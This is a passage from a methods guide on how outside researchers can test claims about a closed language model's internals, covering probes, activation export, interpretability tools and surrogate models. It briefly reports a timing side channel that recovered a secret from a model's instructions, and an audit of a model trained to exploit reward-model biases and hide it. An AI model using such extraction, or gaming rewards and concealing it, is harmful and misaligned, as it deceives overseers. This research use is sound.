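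The matrices had up to about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, cut from Wikipedia articles and other texts, with 50 tokens kept per future to save memory. The models were OLMo, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 7 billion weights, plus Mamba-1.4b, which is not a transformer. None of the matrices was exactly low-rank, but low-rank matrices approximated all of them well, and the error fell steadily as the rank of the approximation rose from 5 to 500.

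The singular values followed a power law, with the i-th value roughly proportional to i^(−α). When α is above 1/2, a fixed rank can approximate the matrix to a given relative accuracy, however many histories and futures one adds. When α is lower, the rank has to grow with the matrix. α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b and also slightly above 1/2 for most of the other trained models, but it was 0.374 for OLMo-1b before any training. α also tended to fall slightly as the matrix grew, so it is uncertain whether a fixed rank would suffice for all possible texts.

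Golowich and colleagues took a target prompt and found weights that made its row of logits approximately equal to a weighted sum of the rows for other prompts. They then generated a continuation of the target prompt without sending it to the model again. At each step, they sent the model the other prompts, each followed by the text generated so far, combined the resulting logits using the same weights, and sampled the next token from the combined logits.

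They tried this with OLMo-1b on 50 prompts, with five continuations of 15 tokens each. The results were closer to the model's true probabilities than those from an earlier checkpoint of the model, or from the model given only the last five tokens. When they calculated the weights from next-token logits alone, the first token was good, but the text soon went wrong. This confirms that the final state at one position leaves out much of what the model will do later.

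The method still worked, though less accurately, when the researchers shuffled the tokens of all the other histories into nonsense. One target prompt described a radio station licensed to Stuart, Oklahoma, and some of the continuations built from nonsense had the station broadcasting to Tulsa, which is also in Oklahoma. This does not mean the information about Oklahoma came from the nonsense. To calculate the weights, the researchers had to query the model on the target prompt followed by thousands of futures, so the weights contained information about that prompt.

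### A linear model with the same outputs

If the matrix of histories and futures had an exact rank of d, B could replace the whole language model with a much simpler one, a time-varying input-switched affine network. The network's state x is a list of d numbers. At step t, it draws the next token from softmax(B_t x), where B_t is a fixed matrix for that step. It then multiplies x by another matrix, which depends on the step and the token drawn, to get the next state. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model over texts of a fixed length has an equivalent network with d dimensions if and only if the matrix has rank at most d wherever one divides the text.

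The state x is a predictive state, a summary of the past that contains everything needed to predict future outputs. B can calculate how x changes from token to token, which would give B something like internal-state dynamics.

The theorem requires an exact rank, which real models don't have. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) extends the approach to approximate ranks. Its algorithm learns an approximate copy of a model's output distribution in a number of steps that grows polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size and the length of the text. The algorithm needs a service that returns the log-probability of every possible next token after any text the user submits. Ordinary samples would not be enough in general, because even models of rank 2 can encode problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from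 samples.

The guarantee also requires the approximation error at rank d to fall like 1/d^C for some sufficiently large constant C. In OLMo2-1b, it fell like 1/d^0.1, and at that rate halving the error takes about a thousand times the rank. The theorem therefore doesn't yet cover real models. However, a simplified version of the algorithm, run with a rank of 4,000 on a very small model trained on children's stories, produced some readable text, including one result about a baby bear who was upset and "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

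### Why equal outputs do not mean equal internal states

Even without these practical problems, B could have an exact predictive state for A's model and still be wrong about what happens inside it, because very different internal processes can produce the same outputs.

Two small hypothetical systems each read two digits, each 0 or 1, write ten filler words, and then output whether the sum of the digits is even or odd. One system, Early, computes the answer immediately and stores only that. The other, Late, stores both digits and computes the answer at the end.

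| Digits | Early's state during the filler | Late's state during the filler | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | even |
| 0 and 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | odd |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | odd |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | even |

A linear probe can read the answer from Early's state in all four cases. From Late's state, it can get at most three right, because no straight line separates (0, 0) and (1, 1) from the other two points. By this test, only Early has settled the answer ten words ahead. But the two systems' outputs are identical at every step. If B interrupts the filler and demands an answer, both give the correct one, since Late can do the calculation whenever it has to answer.

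In control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems from measurements, a difference between two internal states is observable if some sequence of later inputs would make the outputs differ. In Late, the difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is not observable. Merging all the states that are indistinguishable in this way gives the minimal realisation, the smallest system with the same behaviour. The minimal realisation of Late is Early.

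Methods that construct a state from outputs aim for the minimal realisation, the smallest state that reproduces those outputs. In a matrix of histories and futures, "0 and 0" has the same row as "1 and 1", so B would recover Early's state even if the real system were Late. B might then wrongly report that it had confirmed A's claim about activations. For linear systems, minimal realisations are unique up to an invertible change of coordinates, the same ambiguity as G, but the real system may contain any number of extra components that never affect the outputs.

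A transformer could easily work like Late. With attention, the two digits could stay where they first appeared in the text until the model uses them, so the state at a filler word might contain neither the digits nor the answer.

Carlini and colleagues prove a related result for complete transformers. They rotate what every layer adds to the residual stream and adjust the weights that read from the stream to undo the rotation. Rotations don't change a vector's length, so the normalisation steps don't interfere, although one common type of normalisation allows only some rotations. The new model has different weights and activations but gives identical outputs for every prompt. B couldn't tell it from the original, but a probe direction that A had published for the original would generally fail on it.

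Equal outputs constrain the final state z, which a matrix W maps to logits. If two models always give the same logits, then Wz = W′z′ for every prompt, and as long as the columns of W′ are independent, a single fixed matrix converts z into z′. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) treats two models as equivalent if a transformation that leaves the outputs unchanged turns one into the other. It also sets a condition called diversity, which requires the final states and the rows of W to span the whole space.

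Outputs that are close but not identical guarantee less. One construction in that paper rearranges clusters of final states and moves the matching rows of W with them. If a model is almost certain of the next token in every cluster, this hardly changes its probabilities, because each cluster still lines up with the right row. But the clusters now have different neighbours, and there may be no single matrix that converts the old states into the new ones. B should therefore be careful about inferring similar states from similar text, particularly when the text shows only the most likely tokens.

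### When the service returns only text

Without log-probabilities, B has to count. It sends the same prefix n times and records how often a token appears. If the true probability is p, the standard error of the observed rate is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the error to be a fraction r of p itself, B needs

n = (1 − p) / (p r²)

To estimate a probability of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, a tenth of its value, B needs 0.99 / (0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 samples. A 95% confidence interval of ±0.1 percentage points requires almost four times as many. For the same relative standard error, a probability of 50% requires 100 samples, and a probability of one in a million requires about 100 million.

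Given these numbers, B cannot recover the final state from text. B would need accurate log-probabilities for thousands of tokens after every prompt, and most tokens in a vocabulary are extremely unlikely at any given point.

A yes-or-no claim is easier to test. If nearly all forced answers are "yes" or "no", the standard error of the estimated log-odds is 1/√(np(1 − p)), so about 240 samples give a standard error of 0.2 when the difference is 2, Zhang and colleagues' threshold. B would need 720,000 calls to follow 100 transcripts over their last 30 tokens. It could avoid most of these calls by sampling a few answers at every position and taking more only where the preference seems to change.

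If the service accepts a temperature setting, B can also raise it to make rare tokens more common. The temperature divides every logit before the softmax, so a temperature of 2 halves all log-odds. With two possible answers, a probability of 1% becomes 9%. B then has to double the log-odds it measures, which also doubles the error. Even so, measuring the original log-odds to within 0.1 takes about 4,800 samples instead of 10,100.

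### What commercial services return now

It is unclear which current flagship models still return log-probabilities. Providers can withdraw such options at any time, and in 2023 OpenAI removed an especially useful one, which returned log-probabilities for tokens in the user's own prompt. With that option, B could have submitted one of A's transcripts and received a value for every token in a single call. After the change, the interface returned log-probabilities only for tokens the model generated, so B would have to cut the transcript at each position and send a separate query.

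B should therefore test the exact model version that A studied before writing its replication rules. It needs to know how many tokens come with log-probabilities, whether it can combine them with a logit bias, and whether they remain available when the model reasons before answering.

Providers also restrict access to a model's hidden reasoning. *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, a May 2026 blog post by a cryptographer, examines how OpenAI and Anthropic handle it. ChatGPT shows users only a summary of the reasoning. The companies' APIs send the raw reasoning in encrypted form to the customer's application, which can return it with the next message so that the model can continue from it.

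The author couldn't read these blocks, and any change to them produced an error. But both services accepted unmodified blocks in a new conversation, even from a different account. This usually had no visible effect, but in one test with GPT-5.5, a number that the model had reasoned about in the original conversation appeared in its reply in the new one. This suggests that A could give B the encrypted reasoning from its own experiments, and B could recreate a prefix that it can't read. This method could stop working, because the author recommends that both companies stop accepting blocks from other accounts.

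Even when the reasoning is encrypted, the size of a block and the time before a reply both show roughly how long the model reasoned. The author used these measurements to recover a secret number from the model's instructions, by asking the model to do a long calculation if a given binary digit of the number was 1 and a short one if it was 0. B could use them to compare how long the model reasons about different questions, but not to find out when it reached an answer.

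In the post, the author tried to extract system prompts and concluded that neither company adds one when a customer uses the API, although the models readily generated fake ones when asked. If this is right, B can avoid one unknown part of the prefix by using the API instead of the consumer chat products.

Encryption rules out the most direct test of A's claim. To find out when the model settles on an answer, B would have to cut the hidden reasoning at different points and force an answer, but the services reject any block that has been cut. Even if A supplied the reasoning as plain text, B could submit it only as ordinary text, so the model would process a different prefix from the one A measured.

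## Testing a claim on exported activations

Laboratory B cannot see or cut the hidden reasoning of a commercial model, so it might ask Laboratory A to record the activations and send them as a file. B then no longer has to infer internal states from outputs, but it must know exactly what A recorded.

### What the file has to state

Two laboratories could both call their data "activations at the answer" but record different positions. Suppose a reply ends with "The answer is yes". One laboratory records the state at "is", where the model produces "yes". The other records the state at "yes", after the program has fed that word back into the model. A probe can read "yes" from the second recording whether or not earlier activations encoded the answer, because "yes" is the model's input at that position.

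In July 2026, an independent researcher posted *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* on Hugging Face's forum. A commenter replied with a long list of the details a replicator would need. The commenter also compared the two kinds of state in Qwen2.5-0.5B and found them only moderately similar in direction. The table adapts the list for B.

| Detail | How two laboratories can differ | Consequence |
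|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt, token by token | One includes the chat template, which adds role markers around the user's text, and the other runs the bare text | The model processes different prefixes |
| Token position | One takes a single token, the other averages over the reply | The average mixes states from before and after the model settles |
| Prompt or generated tokens | One records the question, the other the reasoning | A probe on the question cannot show when the reasoning settled |
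| Layer numbering | One counts the starting vectors as layer 0, the other counts the first layer as 0 | "Layer 16" means two different layers |
| Point of extraction | One records the residual stream, the other the output of the attention part | One has the running total, the other a single contribution to it |
| Normalisation | One records the last state before the final normalisation, the other after it | The second recording loses differences in length |
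| Numerical precision | One saves 32-bit numbers, the other 16-bit | Small differences, and occasionally large ones |

A common type of normalisation divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. It turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same vector, about (0.85, 1.13). If a model's states grew longer as its confidence in its answer increased, researchers could detect this only in activations recorded before normalisation.

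Khatri's results suggest that precision usually matters less. But one 16-bit format, float16, cannot hold numbers above 65,504, so a careless conversion can turn a model's largest activations into infinities.

A should also supply each transcript's full token sequence and the output probabilities at each position, because B needs them for comparison. The tests below assume the file is genuine, since a good forgery could pass them.

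### New questions and new prompt families

A linear probe on vectors of 4,096 numbers can fit any yes-or-no labels, even random ones, on up to 4,097 examples in general position. Its accuracy on a training set that small is therefore not evidence about the model, so anyone replicating the claim has to test the probe on examples it wasn't trained on.

B should split the data by question rather than by token. Neighbouring tokens in a transcript have similar activations, so if B splits the tokens at random, the probe can match test tokens to a transcript in the training set and repeat its label.

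*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how much a probe's score depends on how the data is divided between training and testing. The researchers patched states from a model's written reasoning into a run in which the model had to answer immediately, then trained probes to distinguish the states that led to the correct answer from those that did not. The probes for LLaMA 3.1 8B had an average AUROC of 0.84 on new questions from the same task. The average fell to 0.71 on other tasks with the same type of reasoning and 0.65 on tasks of a different type.

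For A's claim, a prompt family might be all the questions about sums, or all the prompts with one wording. B can train the probe on every family but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat this for each family. If the probe works on new questions but not on new families, B has confirmed that the answer is readable within the families it tested, which may be all that A claimed.

B also has to choose the layer before looking at the test results, because choosing the best-scoring layer afterwards inflates the score. If the activations contained no information about the answers and 40 layers gave independent results, the best layer would score about 61% on 100 yes-or-no questions by chance. Neighbouring layers give similar results, so the real inflation would be smaller.

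### Predictions without activations

A probe may succeed because its label goes along with something much simpler. B can check this by training a second classifier that sees only the token's position, the length of the reply and the entropy of the output. Entropy measures how spread out the next-token probabilities are:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy, position and length confound some claims more than others. Entropy often falls as a model approaches its answer, so a probe for whether the model has settled on an answer might detect only that it has become more certain of its next word. Entropy alone cannot distinguish a confident "yes" from a confident "no", and neither can position if both answers are equally common at every position, but length might if the model reasons for longer before it says "no".

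If the simple classifier does as well as the probe, B should call the result a finding about confidence rather than about decisions. The result doesn't show that the activations contain no information. Entropy is a function of the final state, so it is reasonable to expect activations to encode it.

In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 750 problems to Qwen3-14B. The problems came from three test sets, chosen to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means choosing the best explanation for a set of observations). A linear probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the type of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But the test sets also differed in layout and vocabulary, so the probe could have been identifying the test set instead.

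They then used a technique called residualising. They predicted each activation from the test set, the number of answer options and the length of the reply, and subtracted the prediction:

residual = activation − predicted activation

A probe on the residuals scored about 33.5%, which is chance for three types. This result is too weak to show that format explains the whole separation, as Sahoo and colleagues conclude. In their data, each type of reasoning has its own test set, so subtracting whatever the test set predicts also subtracts any average difference between types. That made the probe almost certain to fail. They concede that the method may have removed genuine signal and leave to future work a version that removes only length and the number of options.

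If A's "yes" questions all come from one source and its "no" questions from another, the answer and source labels always coincide, and no calculation can separate them. B has to ask for a new recording in which each source supplies both "yes" and "no" questions.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from memorisation. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tell nouns from verbs and other parts of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They define selectivity as

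selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore weak evidence that it found more in the activations than the linear probe did. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, its accuracy on the real task hardly changed and its selectivity rose to 16.6 points.

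Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points versus 31.4). Word identity may simply be easier to read from the first layer.

To adapt this for A's claim, B could give each word a random "yes" or "no" and train a probe to predict that label from the state at the word. A random label for each question would not work, because no probe could predict it for a new question. Shuffling labels between questions is still a useful check, since a score above chance would mean test data had leaked into training.

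Later researchers disputed the design of control tasks. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), these tasks are too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label, so a probe does best by simply memorising the label for each word. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real task. This made it look like the least selective method, although the researchers' other tests suggested the opposite. They questioned the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for predicting random labels, because activations do contain the word's identity, which a probe can use to do well on the control task.

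*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes counting the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule produces a longer message, even if it eventually becomes accurate. The paper reports that this measure, unlike selectivity, does not require careful tuning of the probe.

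Control tasks address memorisation, not confounding, so the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property itself. A probe that detects only the source of each question could be very selective, and B would still need the baselines to reveal the confound.

### Comparing geometry

B may also find that A's original probe fails on a new recording. The following toy example has four states with two numbers each.

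| Eventual answer | Original state | State after a 90° turn |
|---|---|---|
| yes | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| yes | (2, −1) | (1, 2) |
| no | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
| no | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) |

A's probe predicts "yes" when the first number is positive. It gets all four original states right but only two of the four turned states, no better than guessing. If B trains a new probe on the turned states, the new probe uses the second number and gets all four right.

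The fixed probe fails because A's direction does not carry over to the new coordinates, but the retrained probe succeeds, so the answer is still readable. A rotation preserves all distances and angles, so the retrained probe was certain to succeed here, and its success provides no new information about the model. With real recordings, B does not know in advance that the difference is a rotation, so retraining is informative. If the retrained probe also fails on new questions, and B had enough data to train it, the answer is probably not linearly readable in that recording.

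Researchers often compare whole recordings with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be two recordings of the same n texts, with one row per text and the average of each column subtracted. The linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. It amounts to tabulating the dot product of every pair of texts in each recording and measuring how closely the two tables line up, from 0 to 1. For the original and turned states above, the numerator is 272 and so is the denominator, so CKA is 1.

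A's probe can work when CKA is low and fail when it is high. If B multiplies the second number of each original state by 4, CKA between the original and stretched states is 0.47, but A's probe still gets every answer right. Suppose instead that the states are (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and the answer depends on the second number. Setting that number to zero erases the answer, but CKA stays above 0.999 because the first number accounts for nearly all the variation.

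CKA is also biased upwards in small samples. When vectors have thousands of dimensions and there are few texts, each text's dot product with itself is far larger than its dot products with the others. Both tables then have large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, so they look alike whatever the model does. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with p dimensions, CKA is about p/(n + p). With 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.98 for 100 texts, 0.5 for 4,096 texts and 0.09 for 40,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which reduces the bias. B can estimate the bias by shuffling the pairing of texts between X and Y, or use a debiased version of CKA that leaves out the diagonal.

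Procrustes analysis looks for the rotation Q, possibly with a reflection, that brings X closest to Y. The remaining distance is

min ‖XQ − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2s

where s is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY. In the toy example this is 20 + 20 − 2 × 20 = 0. A few random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a rotation can match almost any such set to another, and small samples make Procrustes results look too good as well. B should find Q on some texts and measure the distance on others.

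Procrustes is more useful to B than CKA because it also gives B the rotation Q itself. If A's probe has direction w, B can try the direction Qᵀw on the new recording. In the toy example, this converts (1, 0) into (0, 1), the direction the retrained probe found. Neither measure allows for stretching, so both could show a difference between a model's true final states and the version B recovers from logits, even though a linear probe can read the same information from either.

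### A claim about seven small models

The forum report that prompted the list of extraction details made an independent claim that became narrower under questioning. Its author recorded the internal states of seven small open models, including GPT-2, TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-1B, as they generated text. Linear probes could distinguish stages that the author called syntax-like, decision-like and stabilising, and the author suggested that similar stages recur across architectures.

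In the author's earlier controls, shuffling the labels or replacing the activations with random numbers made the probes fail, and permuting the features destroyed most of the signal. Rotating the activations left accuracy almost unchanged, so the author inferred that the information lies in the geometry of the states rather than in individual neurons.

The reply asked whether the author had retrained the probes after the rotation. If so, any linearly readable property would be expected to give the same result. The two controls also seem inconsistent. Reordering the features in the same way for every example is itself a rotation or reflection, so a retrained probe should still work. The author must have handled the two controls differently, perhaps by shuffling each feature separately across examples.

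In the reply's small check on Qwen2.5-0.5B, the generation step alone strongly predicted labels for early, middle and late stages. Entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens very strongly predicted labels for stabilisation. The check did not use the original author's labels, so it showed a risk but did not refute the report.

The original author accepted the distinction and limited the claim to properties that are "linearly decodable" under one extraction procedure. No one had yet run the position and entropy baselines, so it remains open whether the stages amount to more than position and confidence.

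### Turning activations into text

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. Several groups have instead trained a second language model to describe activations in words, which could help if B does not know what to look for.

In 2025, Anthropic described activation oracles, which answer free-form questions about activations. An oracle usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers put placeholder tokens in its prompt and, in an early layer, add one recorded activation to the oracle's own state at each placeholder. They train it to answer questions about system prompts and yes-or-no questions about texts, and to predict the text just before or after the recorded token.

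The researchers tested oracles on four auditing tasks, such as finding a secret word that a model had learned to hint at but never say. The oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three tasks, but ordinary prompting did better on the fourth. The researchers trained the oracles on the original model and then applied them to versions with further training, so an oracle can still work after some change to the model.

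Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) removed the need for questions in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Their system has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. One part turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers first train both parts on summaries by another model, because some runs without this step degenerated into garbled text. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the describing part for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

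The reconstruction score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect copy. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after reinforcement learning. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so producing one for every token of a long transcript is impractical.

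The descriptions often include invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that does not appear in the text. General themes were more reliable than specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

One audit targeted a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit supposed biases in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. Its training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of these biases. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could work out the root cause of this behavior without access to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say earlier tools had not done this reliably. The autoencoder had not been trained on the documents about the fictional study either.

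This is encouraging for an outsider without training data but not for one without weights, because the autoencoder started from the weights of the audited model, which had learned from those documents. The results also depended on the layer. Text from an autoencoder at a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring system, while text from one two-thirds of the way up mentioned individual biases but not their common source. The researchers had also widened the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which favours tools that read them.

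Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, set a narrower task, which is to list all the instructions that a model has received. PRISM reads the activations at layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of a reply. It uses the frozen weights of the model under study, Qwen3.5-9B, with small trainable additions. The researchers trained it on about 280,000 examples, first to reproduce lists of instructions and then with a reward based on another model's judgement:

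reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Coverage is the share of real instructions that a method lists, and hallucination is the share of its listed items that have no support. On 1,000 test prompts, PRISM reached 77% coverage with 2% hallucination. An activation oracle trained for the same model reached 54% coverage, and GPT-5.5, which saw only the text of the reply, reached 59%. PRISM found 84% of hidden goals, GPT-5.5 found 56% and the oracle found 44%.

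All three tools raise the same practical problem for B. The reader is usually a modified copy of the closed model, so giving it to B would mean giving away something close to the weights. A could instead run the reader on its own servers and let B submit activations or questions, but B would then have to trust A's reader as well as A's file.

### Whose knowledge the description contains

A fluent description of an activation may come from the activation itself, the input text, or the reader model's prior knowledge. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried to separate these sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026). They tested two earlier methods, Patchscopes and LIT. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a reader model that has had no special training, while LIT trains the reader on questions and answers about activations.

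First, they asked questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and reader, LIT answered 64% correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model without any activations, given only the original text and the question, also scored 64%. In a second experiment, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and then answered from the reconstruction. With activations from every token, this did about as well as LIT on most kinds of question. (Exported activations can therefore reveal a confidential prompt, which gives A a reason to hesitate before sharing them.)

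The researchers then trained the target on facts about invented people. When each person's attributes matched what their name suggested, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. When the attributes were also invented, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target had learned the facts.

In a reversed test, the reader had the facts about the invented people and the target did not. A faithful reader should have found none of these facts in the target's activations, but LIT gave them 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of these answers matched by chance.

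B could not avoid needing A's weights by using a reader from another model family. LIT scored at most 20% on every kind of question when Ministral read Llama's activations, but between 41% and 84% when a Llama model read them.

The same concern applies to the newer tools, although Li and colleagues did not test autoencoders or PRISM and used models with only about 8 billion weights. Gressel and colleagues recomputed the activations for the same replies while preventing the reply tokens from drawing on the prompt. PRISM's coverage fell from 77% to 54%, below the 59% that GPT-5.5 reached from the reply alone. The comparison is rough because PRISM was not trained on such activations, but it suggests that much of PRISM's advantage comes from traces of the prompt. Those traces are valuable if B can't see the prompt. If B already has it, B should give the whole transcript to an ordinary language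 model and count only what the activation-reading tool adds.

### Readable information and causes

PRISM also recovered instructions from the model's activations when the model did not follow them. Qwen3.5-9B complied with none of 1,500 harmful requests from one collection, but PRISM still listed 62% of the adversarial instructions. Gressel and colleagues say that their labels do not show which instructions shaped a reply.

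The same limit applies to probes, including those trained to detect lying. Even if A records new activations for inputs that B chose, B can show only that changing the input changes both the activation and the output. To test a causal claim, somebody has to change the activation while keeping the input fixed, then let the model continue its computation.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, the researchers turned the last state of a direct-answer prompt towards a new direction before the model replied. They built a separate direction for each question from the states that had led to correct or incorrect answers. Average accuracy across 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in LLaMA 3.1 8B, but stayed at 46% when they averaged the directions within each task. The increase shows that the state affects the answer, but the method is not a practical way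 to improve a model because the researchers had to know the right answers to build the directions.

They also avoided using their probes' weights as directions. A linear probe learns to cancel noise as well as detect the signal, so its weights do not generally point along the difference between the two groups of states. If A edited activations along its probe's direction and the answer did not change, some other direction might still control it.

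Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their descriptions by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's state. The rhyme changed about half the time. In another test, they edited a description so that even numbers earned a penalty instead of a reward, and the model gave odd numbers more often. But the model's original behaviour of choosing even numbers to earn the reward was hard to reproduce on the public API, so an outsider could fail to find the behaviour whose cause they want to test.

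B's best option is to design the intervention and ask A to run it. B would specify the layer, the token, the edit and the result that would count against the claim. As a control, B would also specify edits of the same size in random directions. Sahoo and colleagues ran this control on up to 15 problems that their model had got wrong. The targeted edit corrected 40% and random edits corrected 32% on average. Five of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the targeted one, which gives a p-value of (5 + 1)/(20 + 1), or 0.29. With 20 random directions, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, so B should ask A to test several hundred.

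## Using an open-weight model as a stand-in for a closed one

If Laboratory A won't run the interventions that Laboratory B has designed, B can run them on an open-weight model such as Qwen or Llama, which serves as a surrogate for A's closed model. B can record every layer of the open model, edit its activations and repeat A's experiment in full.

If A claims that reasoning models in general settle on an answer early, an open model is another case, and B's experiment is a conceptual replication. If A's claim is about its own model, B needs some reason to think the open model's result also holds there. Similar answers from the two models aren't enough, since the hypothetical systems Early and Late gave identical outputs even though only Early stored the answer in advance. B has to compare the two models on whatever is closest to the claim among the things the closed model's interface allows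 B to measure.

### Four kinds of fidelity

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested how well eleven models from the Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini families could stand in for one another. The researchers had the weights of five models (Llama 3.1-8B and four sizes of Qwen 2.5). They could access the other six, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, only through interfaces that return log-probabilities.

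Their main benchmark, BoolQ, has 3,270 passages, each with a true-or-false question. For each question they read the final state along one direction by computing the log-odds ℓ, the log-probability of "true" minus that of "false" at the first token of the answer. (They added up the probabilities of different spellings, such as "True" and "TRUE".)

They then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change:

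attribution of sentence i = ℓ(whole prompt) − ℓ(prompt without sentence i)

If the log-odds are 3 with the whole prompt and 1 without the second sentence, that sentence has an attribution of 2, meaning it pushes the model towards "true". The four kinds of fidelity defined from these measurements all use r², the squared correlation, which is 1 if a straight line perfectly predicts one model's values from the other's and 0 if it predicts nothing.

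| Fidelity | What it compares | What B needs | Median r² on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | The two models' log-odds for each question | Log-probabilities from both | 0.718 |
| Attribution | The two models' attributions for each sentence | Log-probabilities from both | 0.451 |
| Mechanistic | The same internal measurement in both models | Weights of both | 0.904 for average attention |
| Cross-level | An internal measurement in the surrogate and the other model's attributions | Weights of the surrogate, log-probabilities from the other | 0.002 for average attention |

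The first two medians cover all 55 pairs of models. For the 30 pairs of one open and one hosted model, which is B's situation, the medians were lower, at 0.669 for prediction and 0.404 for attribution.

Two models can give similar answers while depending on different parts of the text. The gap between prediction fidelity and attribution fidelity was larger when Chlenski and colleagues removed single words instead of sentences. Prediction fidelity stayed at 0.719, but attribution fidelity fell to 0.168. Attribution fidelity fell just as far between open models, which give the same results on every run, so noise doesn't explain the drop.

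The other benchmarks were ANLI (whether one statement follows from another), WinoGrande (filling a blank with one of two options) and RACE (multiple-choice reading comprehension). Across all benchmarks, prediction fidelity was higher than attribution fidelity in 360 of 385 comparisons. On WinoGrande, even prediction fidelity was only 0.224, so a surrogate that works well for one task may not work for another.

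To find the noise floor for BoolQ, they shuffled one model's attributions among prompt parts that had the same role and position, and whose prompts had received the same answers from both models. This left an r² of 0.175, nearly all of it from the question, because removing the question pushes any model away from whatever answer it gave. On passage sentences alone, the floor was 0.017 and the observed r² was 0.404, so the agreement there reflects what the sentences say. To find the ceiling, they ran every model five times. Even GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the noisiest pair, were consistent enough across runs to allow an r² of 0.913, so the models really do differ in what their answers depend on.

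### Holding the correct answer fixed

The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is partly an effect of mixing questions whose answer is "true" with questions whose answer is "false". Suppose two models have these log-odds on eight questions:

| Correct answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| true | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 3, 5, 3, 5 |
| false | −3, −3, −5, −5 | −3, −5, −3, −5 |

Over all eight questions, r² is 0.89. Within either row it is 0, so the first model's confidence about a question does not help predict the second's. The high overall figure shows only that both models get the answers right.

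This problem affects attributions less, because an attribution is the difference between a model's log-odds with and without a given sentence. If the correct answer being "true" adds 4 to both, the 4 cancels out.

In the BoolQ data, median prediction fidelity fell to 0.498 among questions whose answer was "true" and 0.407 among those whose answer was "false". Attribution fidelity hardly changed, at 0.428 and 0.429. When Chlenski and colleagues kept only questions that both models had answered correctly, the order reversed. Prediction fidelity was 0.214 on "true" questions and 0.197 on "false" ones, while attribution fidelity was 0.559 and 0.508. The selection accounts for some of this reversal, because it leaves only log-odds on one side of zero, and a narrower range of values tends to lower a correlation.

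So prediction fidelity mostly measures whether two models choose the same answer. It is still a useful first screen, because pairs with high prediction fidelity nearly always had high attribution fidelity too (rank correlation of 0.94).

### What internal measurements add

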